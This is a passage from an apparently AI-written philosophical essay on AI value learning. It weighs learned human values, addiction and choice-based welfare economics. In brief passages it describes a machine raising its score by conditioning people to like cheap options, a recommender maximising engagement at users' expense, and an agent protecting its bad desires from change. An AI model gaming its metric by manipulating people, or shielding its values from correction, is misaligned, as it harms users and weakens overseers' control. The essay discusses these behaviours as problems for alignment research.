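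Mill believed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that climbed a barrier to reach an electrified rod. His defence of acquired ends therefore covers only those that bring pleasure, or whose loss brings pain.

### The sailor and the sea

The American psychologist Gordon Allport defended acquired ends without tying them to pleasure. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he described a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. The man later became a wealthy banker and no longer needed a sailor's wages, but he longed for the sea more than ever. Allport called the remaining tie between the longing and the wages "historical, not functional". The longing grew out of the need to earn a living but no longer depends on it, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it.

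Allport had many other examples. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays with the subject for life. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child for fear of what the neighbours will say, but sticks by him years later when they criticise her for indulging him. Allport also cited an experiment in which a researcher painted rats' ears with an irritating liquid. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation.

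Some of this evidence is weak. The ear-cleaning could be a habit, and nobody would say the rats valued it. The sailor may have found other rewards at sea, such as company and open air, which never depended on his wages. The craftsman is a better example because his standards cost him money and win him no praise, although doing something well may be rewarding in itself.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practised activities turned into motives, as Allport claimed, people would feel an ever stronger urge to walk, talk and get dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver just uses the car to get somewhere. Art, science and love last as interests, he argued, because nobody ever finishes with them. By this test, the commuter's coffee stop was no longer a motive once it became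 automatic, which seems right. But the test works less well for contentment. An old man who is happy with his garden as it is isn't trying to complete anything, yet he would still mind losing it.

### How much do people learn from reward?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, supports the first premise. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, those strengthened thoughts make another evening together more likely. Pope and Turner call a learned influence of this kind a shard, and they think human values consist of shards.

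Their argument starts from what genes can and can't build. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but they can hardly specify one that responds to a particular friend or an embarrassing text message, because each brain forms those concepts during life and stores them in its own way. So genes supply some crude rewards, and learning has to supply the rest. A baby rewarded by apple juice first learns to grab a carton in front of her, then to turn round for one behind her, and eventually to plan how to get one.

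At each step, her brain strengthens thoughts about juice because they came before the reward. She ends up wanting juice, but she has no particular reason to want the reward signal, and an electrode that produced the signal without juice wouldn't appeal to her. Turner made the same point about artificial learners in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), writing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

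The theory can explain some familiar oddities. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the same money to save a child far away. If people were mostly rewarded for helping in person, their wish to help should be strongest in person. Some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle, which is odd if their desire for sweets is fixed, but makes sense if seeing sweets strengthens the desire and they can plan around it. But these explanations were devised after the facts were known, so they are weak evidence for the theory.

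Research on human learning supports shard theory only in part. Conditioning depends heavily on context, as the theory requires. But people take many of their long-term aims from what others do and tell them, and they can connect experiences from very different settings by thinking deliberately. Genes may also do more than supply crude rewards. A dog brought up in a family doesn't acquire the family's values, and twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable. A shard theorist can reply that genes might change how strongly people respond to various rewards without specifying any opinion. The original account of shard theory also sets aside conditioned reinforcers, although most of the animal evidence for acquired ends comes from them.

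The first premise is therefore too strong. Adults learned nearly all their particular ends, but not all of them from reward. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a machine that counted only innate rewards would also miss ends learned in other ways, such as when a girl takes up her grandmother's religion by imitation.

### Whose ends are they?

Mill's view of character also supports the second premise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *happiness desire and will* quotes his view that a person has a character if his desires express his own nature "as it has been developed and modified by his own culture". By "culture" he probably meant self-cultivation more than the person's society. On this view, learning can make a desire more fully one's own.

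Innate desires have no better claim to respect than acquired ones. We don't choose our innate taste for sugar. It spread because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, yet we don't conclude that someone eating cake really values only descendants. Likewise, the clerk grew fond of the bell because of coffee, but that doesn't show that coffee is what she really values.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives the example of a baby who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and whose mother's presence regularly comes before both. Through reward-based learning, he comes to want his mother for her own sake. Few people would say that his love for her at forty is really a desire for those early comforts.

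A hedonist could still reject the premise by denying that people acquire ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), psychological hedonists hold that people have one intrinsic desire, the innate desire for pleasure, and want everything else as a means to it. The man would then want his mother's company only for the pleasure it gives. But if pleasure were all he wanted, he should accept a drug that gave him the same pleasure and let him forget her, and he presumably wouldn't.

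This defence shows only that learning a value doesn't by itself make it foreign to a person. Some ways of acquiring a desire might still make it foreign. For example, the man who began gambling while taking Parkinson's medication hadn't cultivated his desire to gamble.

### Serving innate reward instead

A designer could accept all this and still want the machine to serve whatever underlies acquired values. The philosopher Patrick Butlin examined this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He defined a person's reward function as the innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Books, sports, ice cream and particular friendships are not included, because people have to learn to value them.

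Innate rewards are an attractive target because they are more fundamental than acquired values. Someone who had grown up in another country would love different books and people, but would have been born with much the same rewards.

Butlin tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little suffering. If social rewards depend on real relationships, it would also include friends and family. It might include knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities too, since there is evidence that people are naturally motivated to learn, explore and play, and some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself an innate reward.

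His doubts begin with where reward comes from. The brain has to generate reward signals from what the senses detect, because the outside world doesn't supply them. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore locates the learning agent inside the head, where it receives signals from the rest of the brain. An electrode that produced the right signals would then give someone a high-reward life. If pleasure is reward, so would the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that feeds people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. People may not even have a single reward function. The brain's several learning systems might each use a different one, or reinforcement learning might be the wrong model of human choice.

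In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described a conflict between two requirements for reward. It has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but also be what gives things their basic value for the person. A signal for sweetness meets the first requirement but seems unlikely to meet the second.

A machine that served innate reward would also treat people as replaceable. Suppose a man gets 8 units of innate social reward from an evening with an old friend and 9 from an evening with a cheerful stranger. The machine would arrange the evening with the stranger. It would count the man's grief at losing his friend as a harm, but it could remove that harm just as well by making him forget the friend as by bringing the friend back.

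### Feelings attached to concepts

Sotala looks for the target of value inference among the things people have learned. He first criticizes the economist's idea of a preference because it captures what people choose but not why. In a test called Less Is More, children know that they will get the treats on the tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the fuller tray anyway, so someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

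People's reasons for wanting something also matter when the world changes. American law used to give landowners control of all the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court restricted this right, presumably because flights overhead took away little that landowners cared about. A machine given only the information that people wanted ownership to extend upwards without limit could not have reached that decision.

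Sotala instead proposes treating values as concepts that summarise rewarding situations, and he suggests that each concept carries part of the brain's value function as a feeling. The thought of home feels good and the thought of a dark alley feels bad, and these feelings are estimates of how things will turn out. They behave like estimates in that they change with the state of the body, as in the salt-starved rats, and spread to situations that might lead to the expected outcome. Someone afraid of snakes, for example, may start by refusing trips to the zoo and end up anxious about any outing that might lead there.

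A value learner built on this idea would first find out what rewards a person, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For something new, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. It would also check its own plans against the map, and would rule out rewiring the person's brain for pleasure because most people are horrified by the thought. A machine that served innate reward would not have that reason to rule it out.

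However, a value function can rate means almost as highly as ends. Suppose lunch is worth 10 and each minute in the canteen queue is worth 9 because it leads to lunch. A machine that treated these values as rewards would score ten minutes of queuing at 90 and lunch at 10, so it would keep people in the queue. Sotala's test of whether a value would outlast its original reward could separate means from ends, but as the clerk's case showed, the answer can be hard to infer from behaviour.

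His preference for liking over wanting rests on an intuition that things people both want and enjoy matter more to them than things they only want, which can resemble compulsions. This intuition fits many cravings, but it fits poorly when a father gets up for the third time in a night to comfort a crying baby. He wants to do it and doesn't enjoy it, yet it may be among the things he cares about most.

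A related proposal equates people's preferences with the estimates of the brain's critic. In many artificial learners, an actor chooses what to do and a critic judges how good the situation is. On this view, people differ from other animals mainly in the range of things their critic can rate, including abstractions such as freedom. Heroin is an awkward case. The critic of someone who has never tried it would probably respond very strongly if they did, but it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. Defenders reply that the critic also rates imagined outcomes, and rates life as an addict very low. That reply is fair, but it means that the machine must know what the person believes would follow from each choice, as well as the critic's ratings.

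### Reward as evidence

In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) propose that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them using reward as evidence. They start from everyday remarks, such as "I thought I wanted it until I tried it", in which the speaker reports a mistaken belief about their own values. They deny that values are any kind of reward or estimate of reward.

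One example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that he values it. Then someone tells him that he is eating ant larvae, and disgust lowers his opinion of the dish. Later, he reflects that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, so he would have felt disgust whether or not the dish conflicted with his values. He therefore takes the disgust less seriously.

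Probability theorists call this step explaining away. Suppose the man starts out 50% confident that eating larvae really goes against his values, and that if it does, he has a 90% chance of feeling disgust. If he had only a 10% chance of feeling disgust otherwise, feeling it would raise his confidence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. But if the built-in aversion would produce disgust 80% of the time anyway, his confidence rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

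This view sensibly treats acquired values as a person's best current account of what they value, built from a lifetime of evidence, which a machine should take seriously but treat as open to correction. It is less clear what the evidence is evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell say that values are a structure in the mind, distinct from what people choose, say or enjoy, but they don't explain how to recognise such a structure. The remarks they start from could also be figures of speech. For example, a man who says he thought he wanted to be a lawyer may have truly wanted it and then stopped wanting it.

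### Desires that stop short of reward

People's desires don't match their rewards exactly, and Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that this matters. His essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is about future AI systems that learn as brains do, but it draws on human examples. He distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity and wanting to do it again. With enough experience, the second kind makes desires match reward more and more closely, so that people come to want its loopholes too, such as drugs.

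People often avoid experiences that would change what they want. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

Compassion may also fail to track reward. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and give him a small bubble tea for his wife, without anyone ever knowing. He would refuse, although the aliens are too far away for him ever to see or hear. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise suffering only when other people are present, so people who get away with harming someone out of sight don't gradually learn that it is fine. The mechanism is a hypothesis, but if something like it is right, a machine that "corrected" people's desires to fit their rewards would remove some of their best desires.

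Stopping at acquired values also causes problems. What people end up valuing depends partly on which experiences they happened to have first. Acquired concepts can also be too vague for new cases, such as whether some future technology counts as human flourishing. Byrnes thinks that people deal with such cases by consulting their social instincts again. If so, a value learner that kept a person's acquired values but discarded the innate rewards would also make mistakes, because it couldn't extend those values as the person would. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that instinct can't explain how far compassion now reaches, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without seeing anything wrong with slavery. The commenter credits culture and reasoning with much of the change.

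### Desire as a kind of learning

Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his theory. Most philosophers instead define desire through action, so that wanting tea means being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea. On Schroeder's theory, the woman at her parents' house would desire the biscuit tin itself if having it reinforced whatever she had done to get it, as food does for a hungry animal. Acting, feeling pleasure and paying attention would be common effects of the desire, not part of the desire itself.

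If this theory is right, an acquired end is a desire in exactly the same sense that hunger is. But the theory also oddly implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

A more practical problem is that predictions of reward also drive learning. In the tone and juice example, the light gained its value from the tone, although the tone was only a sign of juice. Read loosely, the theory would imply that the monkey desires the tone. Butlin recognises that learned values shape later learning, so he avoids this problem by restricting the reward function to innate dispositions. Schroeder can't do the same without excluding acquired ends. He needs a way to distinguish an outcome that drives learning in its own right from one that merely predicts another outcome, and the obvious test is to spoil the predicted outcome.

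### Would the argument protect a craving?

Smokers learn to crave cigarettes from reward, much as the sailor may have learned to love the sea. If learning from reward doesn't discredit the sailor's love, it is hard to see how it could discredit the craving.

Mill answered that habit can keep people doing what they no longer desire, as in cases of "hurtful indulgence". What comes from habit, he wrote, "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". On this view, a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes has a habit, not an acquired end. Where an acquired desire does bring pleasure, Mill approves of it only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness. His account of habit is out of date, because a smoker's craving can be neither habit nor pleasure. Harm to the general happiness is still a reason to limit the craving, but it doesn't show that the craving isn't the smoker's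 own.

Allport's principle of functional autonomy covers cravings too. He quotes a confined drinker whose thirst for alcohol still came back every three weeks after months without a drink, and he explains it by the same principle as the sailor's longing. He adds that smokers crave the ritual and the break as well as the tobacco. Allport wanted to explain why motives last, so his principle gives a machine no basis for helping the sailor but not the drinker.

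Shard theory also counts a craving as a value, because it counts any learned influence on decisions. But having a value in this sense doesn't mean wanting to keep it. A man who is afraid of spiders may plan to overcome his fear, and whatever moves him to make the plan is a value too. The theory then needs a way to decide between the fear and the motive for overcoming it.

Sotala would set aside a craving that brings no enjoyment. He could also represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, though he admits his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. But many people enjoy what they crave, as the long study of young drinkers suggested.

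On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the smoker can treat the craving as weak evidence of what they value, because nicotine acts on the brain's reward system in almost anyone. This is a good answer, but it needs a way to decide which causes count as interference. Hormones also help parents bond with a newborn, but nobody concludes from this that the parents don't really value their child.

Byrnes can explain why a machine should help a non-smoker avoid cigarettes, since doing so protects what the person wants now. His account is less useful once the person is addicted, because the craving is then one of the things the person wants. As he points out about AI systems, an agent can protect its bad desires from change as well as its good ones.

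Schroeder can say that a smoker's craving has more influence than its strength as a desire would explain. A sleepy mother does less for her child's welfare without desiring it less, and the sight of a cigarette packet might similarly give a weak desire unusual control over what the smoker does. But on his theory, the natural measure of a desire's strength is how much learning its satisfaction causes, and addictive drugs cause a great deal. He would have to argue that the drug causes this learning directly, so the amount of learning doesn't reflect how much the smoker desires a cigarette.

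Butlin's test excludes the craving for nicotine most firmly, because a life full of such cravings, all satisfied, wouldn't be good. The test relies on a view of what makes a life go well, which the machine hasn't learned from the smoker's values.

None of this justifies the design that ignores the clerk's bell. The argument is against discarding acquired values as a class, and it can allow that some deserve less weight than others. The smoker is a fairly easy case for giving a value less weight, because he has decided to stop and a machine can support that decision. The man with Parkinson's disease is a harder case. He says he wants to gamble, he may well enjoy it, and he hasn't asked anyone for help. To justify overruling him, a designer would have to appeal to the harm the gambling does or to the medicine that started it.

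## The case for treating cue-driven choices as mistakes

A smoker who has decided to quit may still light up when he sees a packet of cigarettes. A value learner would need a reason to give his decision more weight than his behaviour, and some economists offer one that doesn't depend on a view about how people should live. They argue that certain cues stop people from weighing their options properly. If so, smoking the cigarette is a mistake and poor evidence of what he wants.

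### Hot and cold states

In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), Bernheim and Rangel turned this argument into a model of addiction. They published a revised version in 2004. In the model, a person is always in one of two states. In the cold state, he considers all his options and their consequences, including how using a drug today will affect his chances of using it later. In the hot state, he uses the drug regardless of his considered preference. Cues can move him from the cold state to the hot one, and this becomes more likely the more he has used the drug, because past use turns more of his surroundings into cues.

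Bernheim and Rangel think cues do this by capturing attention. The smell of a barbecue turns people's thoughts to food, which is usually a helpful shortcut. A drug cue turns an addict's thoughts to the high and away from everything else. They cite Walter Mischel's experiments as evidence that attention matters. In these experiments, children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. Covering the small treat made the children much more patient, although it didn't change what they would get.

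Some invented figures show what the model implies for an observer. Suppose the smoker never smokes in the cold state, and his chance of entering the hot state is 0.6 on the day after he smokes and 0.2 on the day after he doesn't. In the long run, the share of days on which he smokes, x, satisfies

x = 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x)

which makes x one third. If an observer applied the usual choice rule with β at 1, smoking would seem to be worth only about 0.7 less to him than not smoking. The estimate would be the same for someone who slightly preferred not to smoke and for someone who dreaded it, because in this model the frequency of smoking depends only on the cues.

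We can learn more from his cold-state choices. Suppose a longer walk home avoids the tobacconist and halves both chances, to 0.3 and 0.1, but the extra time and effort make each day worse for him by 0.5. He would then smoke on an eighth of days instead of a third. If he takes the longer walk, he accepts a loss of 0.5 a day to lower his average daily chance of smoking by about 0.21, so he must consider a day of smoking at least 2.4 worse than a day without.

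Bernheim and Rangel therefore judge his welfare by what he prefers in the cold state and disregard what he does in the hot one. In their model, a tax can't deter someone in the hot state, so it only takes money from him. In some circumstances, the model even supports subsidising an addictive substance that people already consume too much of.

### Rational addiction

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1986) explains addiction without assuming that addicts make mistakes. In the theory, each cigarette makes the next one more worth having, and the smoker takes this into account from the start. His craving grows, but the underlying preferences that produce it stay the same. He smokes because he expects a life with cigarettes to be better for him than a life without them, so a machine built on this theory would keep supplying him with cigarettes.

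Some of the theory's predictions sound surprising for rational people. It predicts that addicts will end strong addictions abruptly, because each cigarette smoked while cutting down sustains the desire for more. It also predicts that they will respond more to a permanent price rise than to a temporary one, because a planner considers the price of the future cigarettes that today's cigarette will make him want.

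Smokers do respond to prices. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) estimated that higher prices would reduce smoking among current smokers, though younger and less educated people seemed to plan less far ahead. There is also evidence that smokers cut down when they expect prices to rise, which is hard to explain if they act only on impulse.

But people can plan ahead and still give too much weight to the present. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that a model of such people makes the same predictions about forward-looking behaviour as the rational addiction model, so evidence about prices can't show whether smoking is a mistake. The two models have very different implications for welfare, because smokers who give too much weight to the present harm their future selves. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that the best tax on a packet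 of cigarettes would be at least a dollar higher than under rational addiction.

Attempts to quit are harder to reconcile with rational addiction. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. Failure alone doesn't prove irrationality, since quitting may turn out to be harder than a person expected. Better evidence comes from people who restrict their own future choices. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them very ill if they drink alcohol. A rational addict has no reason to take it, because he could just not drink. He should also prefer a clinic that supplied drugs on request to one that didn't.

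Present bias also explains why people take disulfiram, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has a reason to prevent it today. Two other observations fit Bernheim and Rangel's theory better than its rivals. Reminding a recovering addict of consequences he already knows about can stop him from using, at least for a while. And addicts sometimes describe a choice as a mistake even while making it. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because an addict who has let his family down may find it easier to say that he couldn't help it than that he wanted the drug more.

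Evidence that cues trigger relapse doesn't settle whether relapse is a mistake. Soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after going home than other young male addicts did, probably because fewer things at home reminded them of the drug. A defender of rational addiction can reply that a cue makes the drug more valuable to the person at that moment, as hunger makes food more valuable. Rational addiction then predicts the same relapse as the theory that cues cause mistakes.

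### When a choice doesn't count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel later developed a more general way of judging welfare that doesn't require discovering a person's true preferences. In this framework, one option is better for a person than another if he never chooses the second when the first is available. They call this unambiguous choice. If his choice between the two depends on when he decides or how the options are presented, the framework leaves them unranked.

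Suppose the smoker can spend his break smoking, walking or sitting at his desk. He walks when no cigarette packet is in view and smokes when one is. He never sits at his desk when he could smoke or walk. A machine using the framework would rank both smoking and walking as better for him than sitting at his desk, but it couldn't rank them against each other. If it disqualified the choices he makes with a packet in view, it would rank walking best.

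Bernheim and Rangel would disqualify a choice as evidence of what a person wants if he misunderstood the options, for example because his attention or memory failed or he predicted the consequences wrongly. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. It would be absurd to infer from this that they want to be run over. A choice counts as a mistake if it is suspect in this way and the person chooses differently when nothing interferes with his understanding.

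The framework handles the office clerk well. Bernheim and Rangel's grounds for suspecting a choice include learning more slowly than the available information allows. A clerk with a stale cached value does this when she has read the notice about the coffee and still walks to the bell. A clerk who likes the bell has misunderstood nothing, so her walks would count as evidence of what she values.

They doubt that easier tests would work. A machine could ask the smoker which of his choices should count, but he would probably not be tempted when he answered, and the dispute is about whether choices made away from temptation deserve more weight. It could also go by what he does most often, but someone surrounded by cigarette packets might usually choose badly, and his rare moments of clear thinking might be the best guide.

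For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel draw on neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting reward, so that choices near drug cues rest on bad information. This is the weakest step in their case. Their own earlier paper quotes a description of a man who felt a sudden craving and rushed out to find heroin, knowing it would be a disaster. Part of his brain may have made a false forecast, but he wasn't misinformed. Bernheim and Rangel mention that an impairment might also matter if it prevents people from doing what they want. That would cover the heroin user, but to apply this criterion a machine would first have to identify what he wanted.

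The man with Parkinson's disease raises a similar difficulty. When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia, the framework allows a substitute, such as the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact. His own choices before he took the drug would be an obvious substitute. But he may understand the odds on a slot machine, and enjoying the game more than he used to isn't a misunderstanding.

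### Compulsion, choice or habit

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in addiction, and their answers affect how much a craving should count as evidence of what a person values. If addiction is a habit, smoking reveals little about what the smoker values now. Habit may well explain why he lights a cigarette without noticing, but it doesn't explain going out to find heroin or hiding a gambling problem, because these take planning.

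The psychiatrist George Ainslie sees addiction as a matter of choice. Ainslie argues that people form temporary preferences for things they expect to regret, because they discount future rewards along a curve called a hyperbola:

present value = A/(1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 5 when he smokes it, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 10 after three days. With the cigarette in front of him, smoking is worth 5 and refusing is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so he smokes. Ten days in advance, smoking is worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and refusing is worth 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so he plans to refuse.

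*Picoeconomics of Addiction 2018* objects to accounts that divide the mind into a hot part and a cold part, because many short-term preferences arise without emotional arousal. This seems right about ordinary lapses, since people calmly put off their tax returns. If it is also right about smoking, a smoker's preference can reverse without a hot state. Both preferences would then belong to the smoker and neither would depend on a misunderstanding, so Bernheim and Rangel's framework would provide no basis for ranking them.

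Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction involves a motivational kind of compulsion. In their view, addicts act on purpose and often with ingenuity, but incentive salience creates urges strong enough to overcome a sincere wish to quit and the prospect of terrible consequences. The urges come in bursts, and not all heavy drug users have them.

This view is compatible with the evidence on prices, because people can resist even a very strong urge when they have a stronger reason to. A rival view is that addicts mainly want relief from withdrawal, which would give a cigarette some real value to the smoker. Robinson and Berridge challenge that view by citing a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal symptoms were fairly mild and brief, with no lengthy disturbance of mood over 28 days. Addicts often relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended.

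Motivational compulsion describes the heroin user better than habit or misinformation does, but that doesn't show that his choice was a mistake or that a machine should ignore it. A mother who runs into a burning house for her child is also acting on an urge that overcomes her fear. Unlike her, the heroin user sincerely wants to be free of his urge, and that is a better reason to discount it than how strong it is.

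### Counting only what people like

A machine could avoid these disputes about mechanisms by using a simpler rule that counts what people enjoy and ignores how strongly anything attracts them. The rule would give no weight to the rats' pursuit of an electrified rod, or to a cocaine user's preference for a button that he considers worthless. However, it would still count any addiction that people enjoy.

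The rule does badly with long, difficult projects. Suppose a retired teacher spends six years compiling a dictionary of her grandmother's dialect. She finds 3,000 of the hours tedious, at −1 each, and enjoys 100, at 5 each, for a total of −2,500. Watching television for the same 3,100 hours, at 1 each, would have totalled 3,100. A machine that counted only liking would steer her towards the television.

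The satisfaction of finishing the dictionary would have to be enormous to make up the difference, and she might work just as hard on a book that she knew would come out after her death. If a defender instead asked how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, her answer would depend partly on what she happened to be thinking about, according to research cited in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly.

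Learning also affects what people like. Studies of evaluative conditioning found that people can come to like something when it is paired with something they already like. Suppose a canteen manager plays cheerful music whenever the staff serve the cheapest soup, and after a few months customers like that soup best. If learned liking counts towards people's welfare, the manager has made them better off, and a machine scored by this rule could raise its score by teaching people to like whatever was easiest to supply. The customers enjoy their lunch more, so it isn't obvious that they have lost anything. But a machine following this rule would have no reason to find out what they would have liked without the music.

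Restricting the rule to unlearned liking would prevent this, but it would discard most of what people enjoy, just as counting only innate rewards would.

### When more engagement means less welfare

Websites that recommend videos already face a version of the smoker's problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a site whose owners care only about their users' welfare but can't observe it. They instead measure how long people stay, and offer more of whatever keeps them there. This is like a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest finished it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

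Like the dieter tempted by a donut, each user in the model has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and system 2's preferences count as the real ones. After each video, system 1 makes the user watch the next one with probability p. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 still wants more after each video with probability q. While it does, a video is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

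A visit therefore has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and then a part that the user doesn't want, which lasts p/(1 − p):

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can predict its average welfare, and it keeps the user away from the site if that would be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The wanted part then lasts five videos and brings a net gain of 5. The owners now try videos that are harder to stop watching but no better, so p rises and nothing else changes:

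| p | Videos watched per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The time users spend on the site doubles while their welfare falls to zero, and then they abruptly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the videos that keep users on the site longest make them no better off than if they had never visited.

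Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.9, users would again watch ten videos per visit, but their welfare would be 10. The owners couldn't distinguish this from the case in the table by measuring the length of visits. They also shouldn't avoid everything that appeals to system 1. If the more tempting videos were somewhat better, so that v was 2 + 0.8p, welfare would rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, and then begin to fall.

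The model leaves out learning by assuming that what users watch today doesn't change what they want tomorrow, so it can't show how a notification sound becomes a cue. It also makes the large assumption that every user has a system 2 with settled preferences.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell causes mistakes, and economists try to work out what the agent inside would have chosen. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and they object that its supporters assume the inner agent is rational without describing any psychology that could make it so.

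One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug, and then asked what they would sell it for, valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for this to make so much difference, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the lower price was too low or the higher one too high.

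In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Hunger may have distorted their judgement, or people who have just had lunch may forget how good a chocolate bar will seem. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because everyone can agree on what would be better. There is no similar agreement about whether an apple is better than a chocolate bar.

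This is also a problem for the claim that the packet distorts the smoker's attention. The packet makes him think about smoking, but a letter from the hospital makes him think about his lungs, and he may have no settled view independent of both. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that he ought to consider everything at once, but even then he might not reach the same answer each time.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees with much of this criticism. If the inner agent's preferences are supposed to already exist in people's minds, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read,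 but that doesn't justify taking books away from people who know less.

Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can be defended because it doesn't need a complete inner ranking. People have more basic desires, such as a desire for sweet food, and they construct preferences between particular options from these. The framework can rely on the choices that stay the same across situations and leave the rest undecided. Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She is then better off with any sum above $7.12 than with the mug, and better off with the mug than with any sum below $3.12. For sums in between, the framework can leave open which she should prefer.

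It can also exclude some mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who turns down a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat. Her refusal rests on a false belief, so a machine could reasonably ignore it, and she would probably take the pie if someone told her it was meat-free.

This is a good defence of the framework, but it does little to support the claim that the smoker's cigarette is a mistake. He knows what smoking does to his lungs, and he may keep smoking however often his doctor explains it. If only misunderstandings can disqualify a choice, the framework gives no grounds for ranking his smoking below his walk.

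## Sorting acquired values by reflection and by origin

Even if a machine can't attribute the smoker's desire for a cigarette to a misunderstanding, it might still discount the craving because he wants to be rid of it. Whether a person wants to be rid of a desire is one of several tests that philosophers have proposed for deciding which desires deserve weight. A value learner could apply each test to an acquired value and return one of three answers: keep, discount or undecided.

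### Wanting to want something

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. In his definitions, as quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have another desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually leads to action. Holton's *Free Will XII* gives the example of someone who wants to go to Mexico and also to France. If she goes to France, her desire to go there was her will.

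To use this as a test, a machine would identify the desire that moves someone and find out whether the person wants to be moved by it. It would keep the desire if the person does and discount it if the person would rather not be. If the person has no view or is torn, the test is inconclusive.

Frankfurt's test distinguishes a smoker who has decided to stop from one who smokes happily, even if both buy the same number of packets and the sight of a packet sets off the same burst of dopamine in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) draws the same contrast between two addicts whose urges are equally irresistible. On a strict version of this view, the addict who would rather resist fails to govern himself, while the one who has no objection to his addiction acts autonomously.

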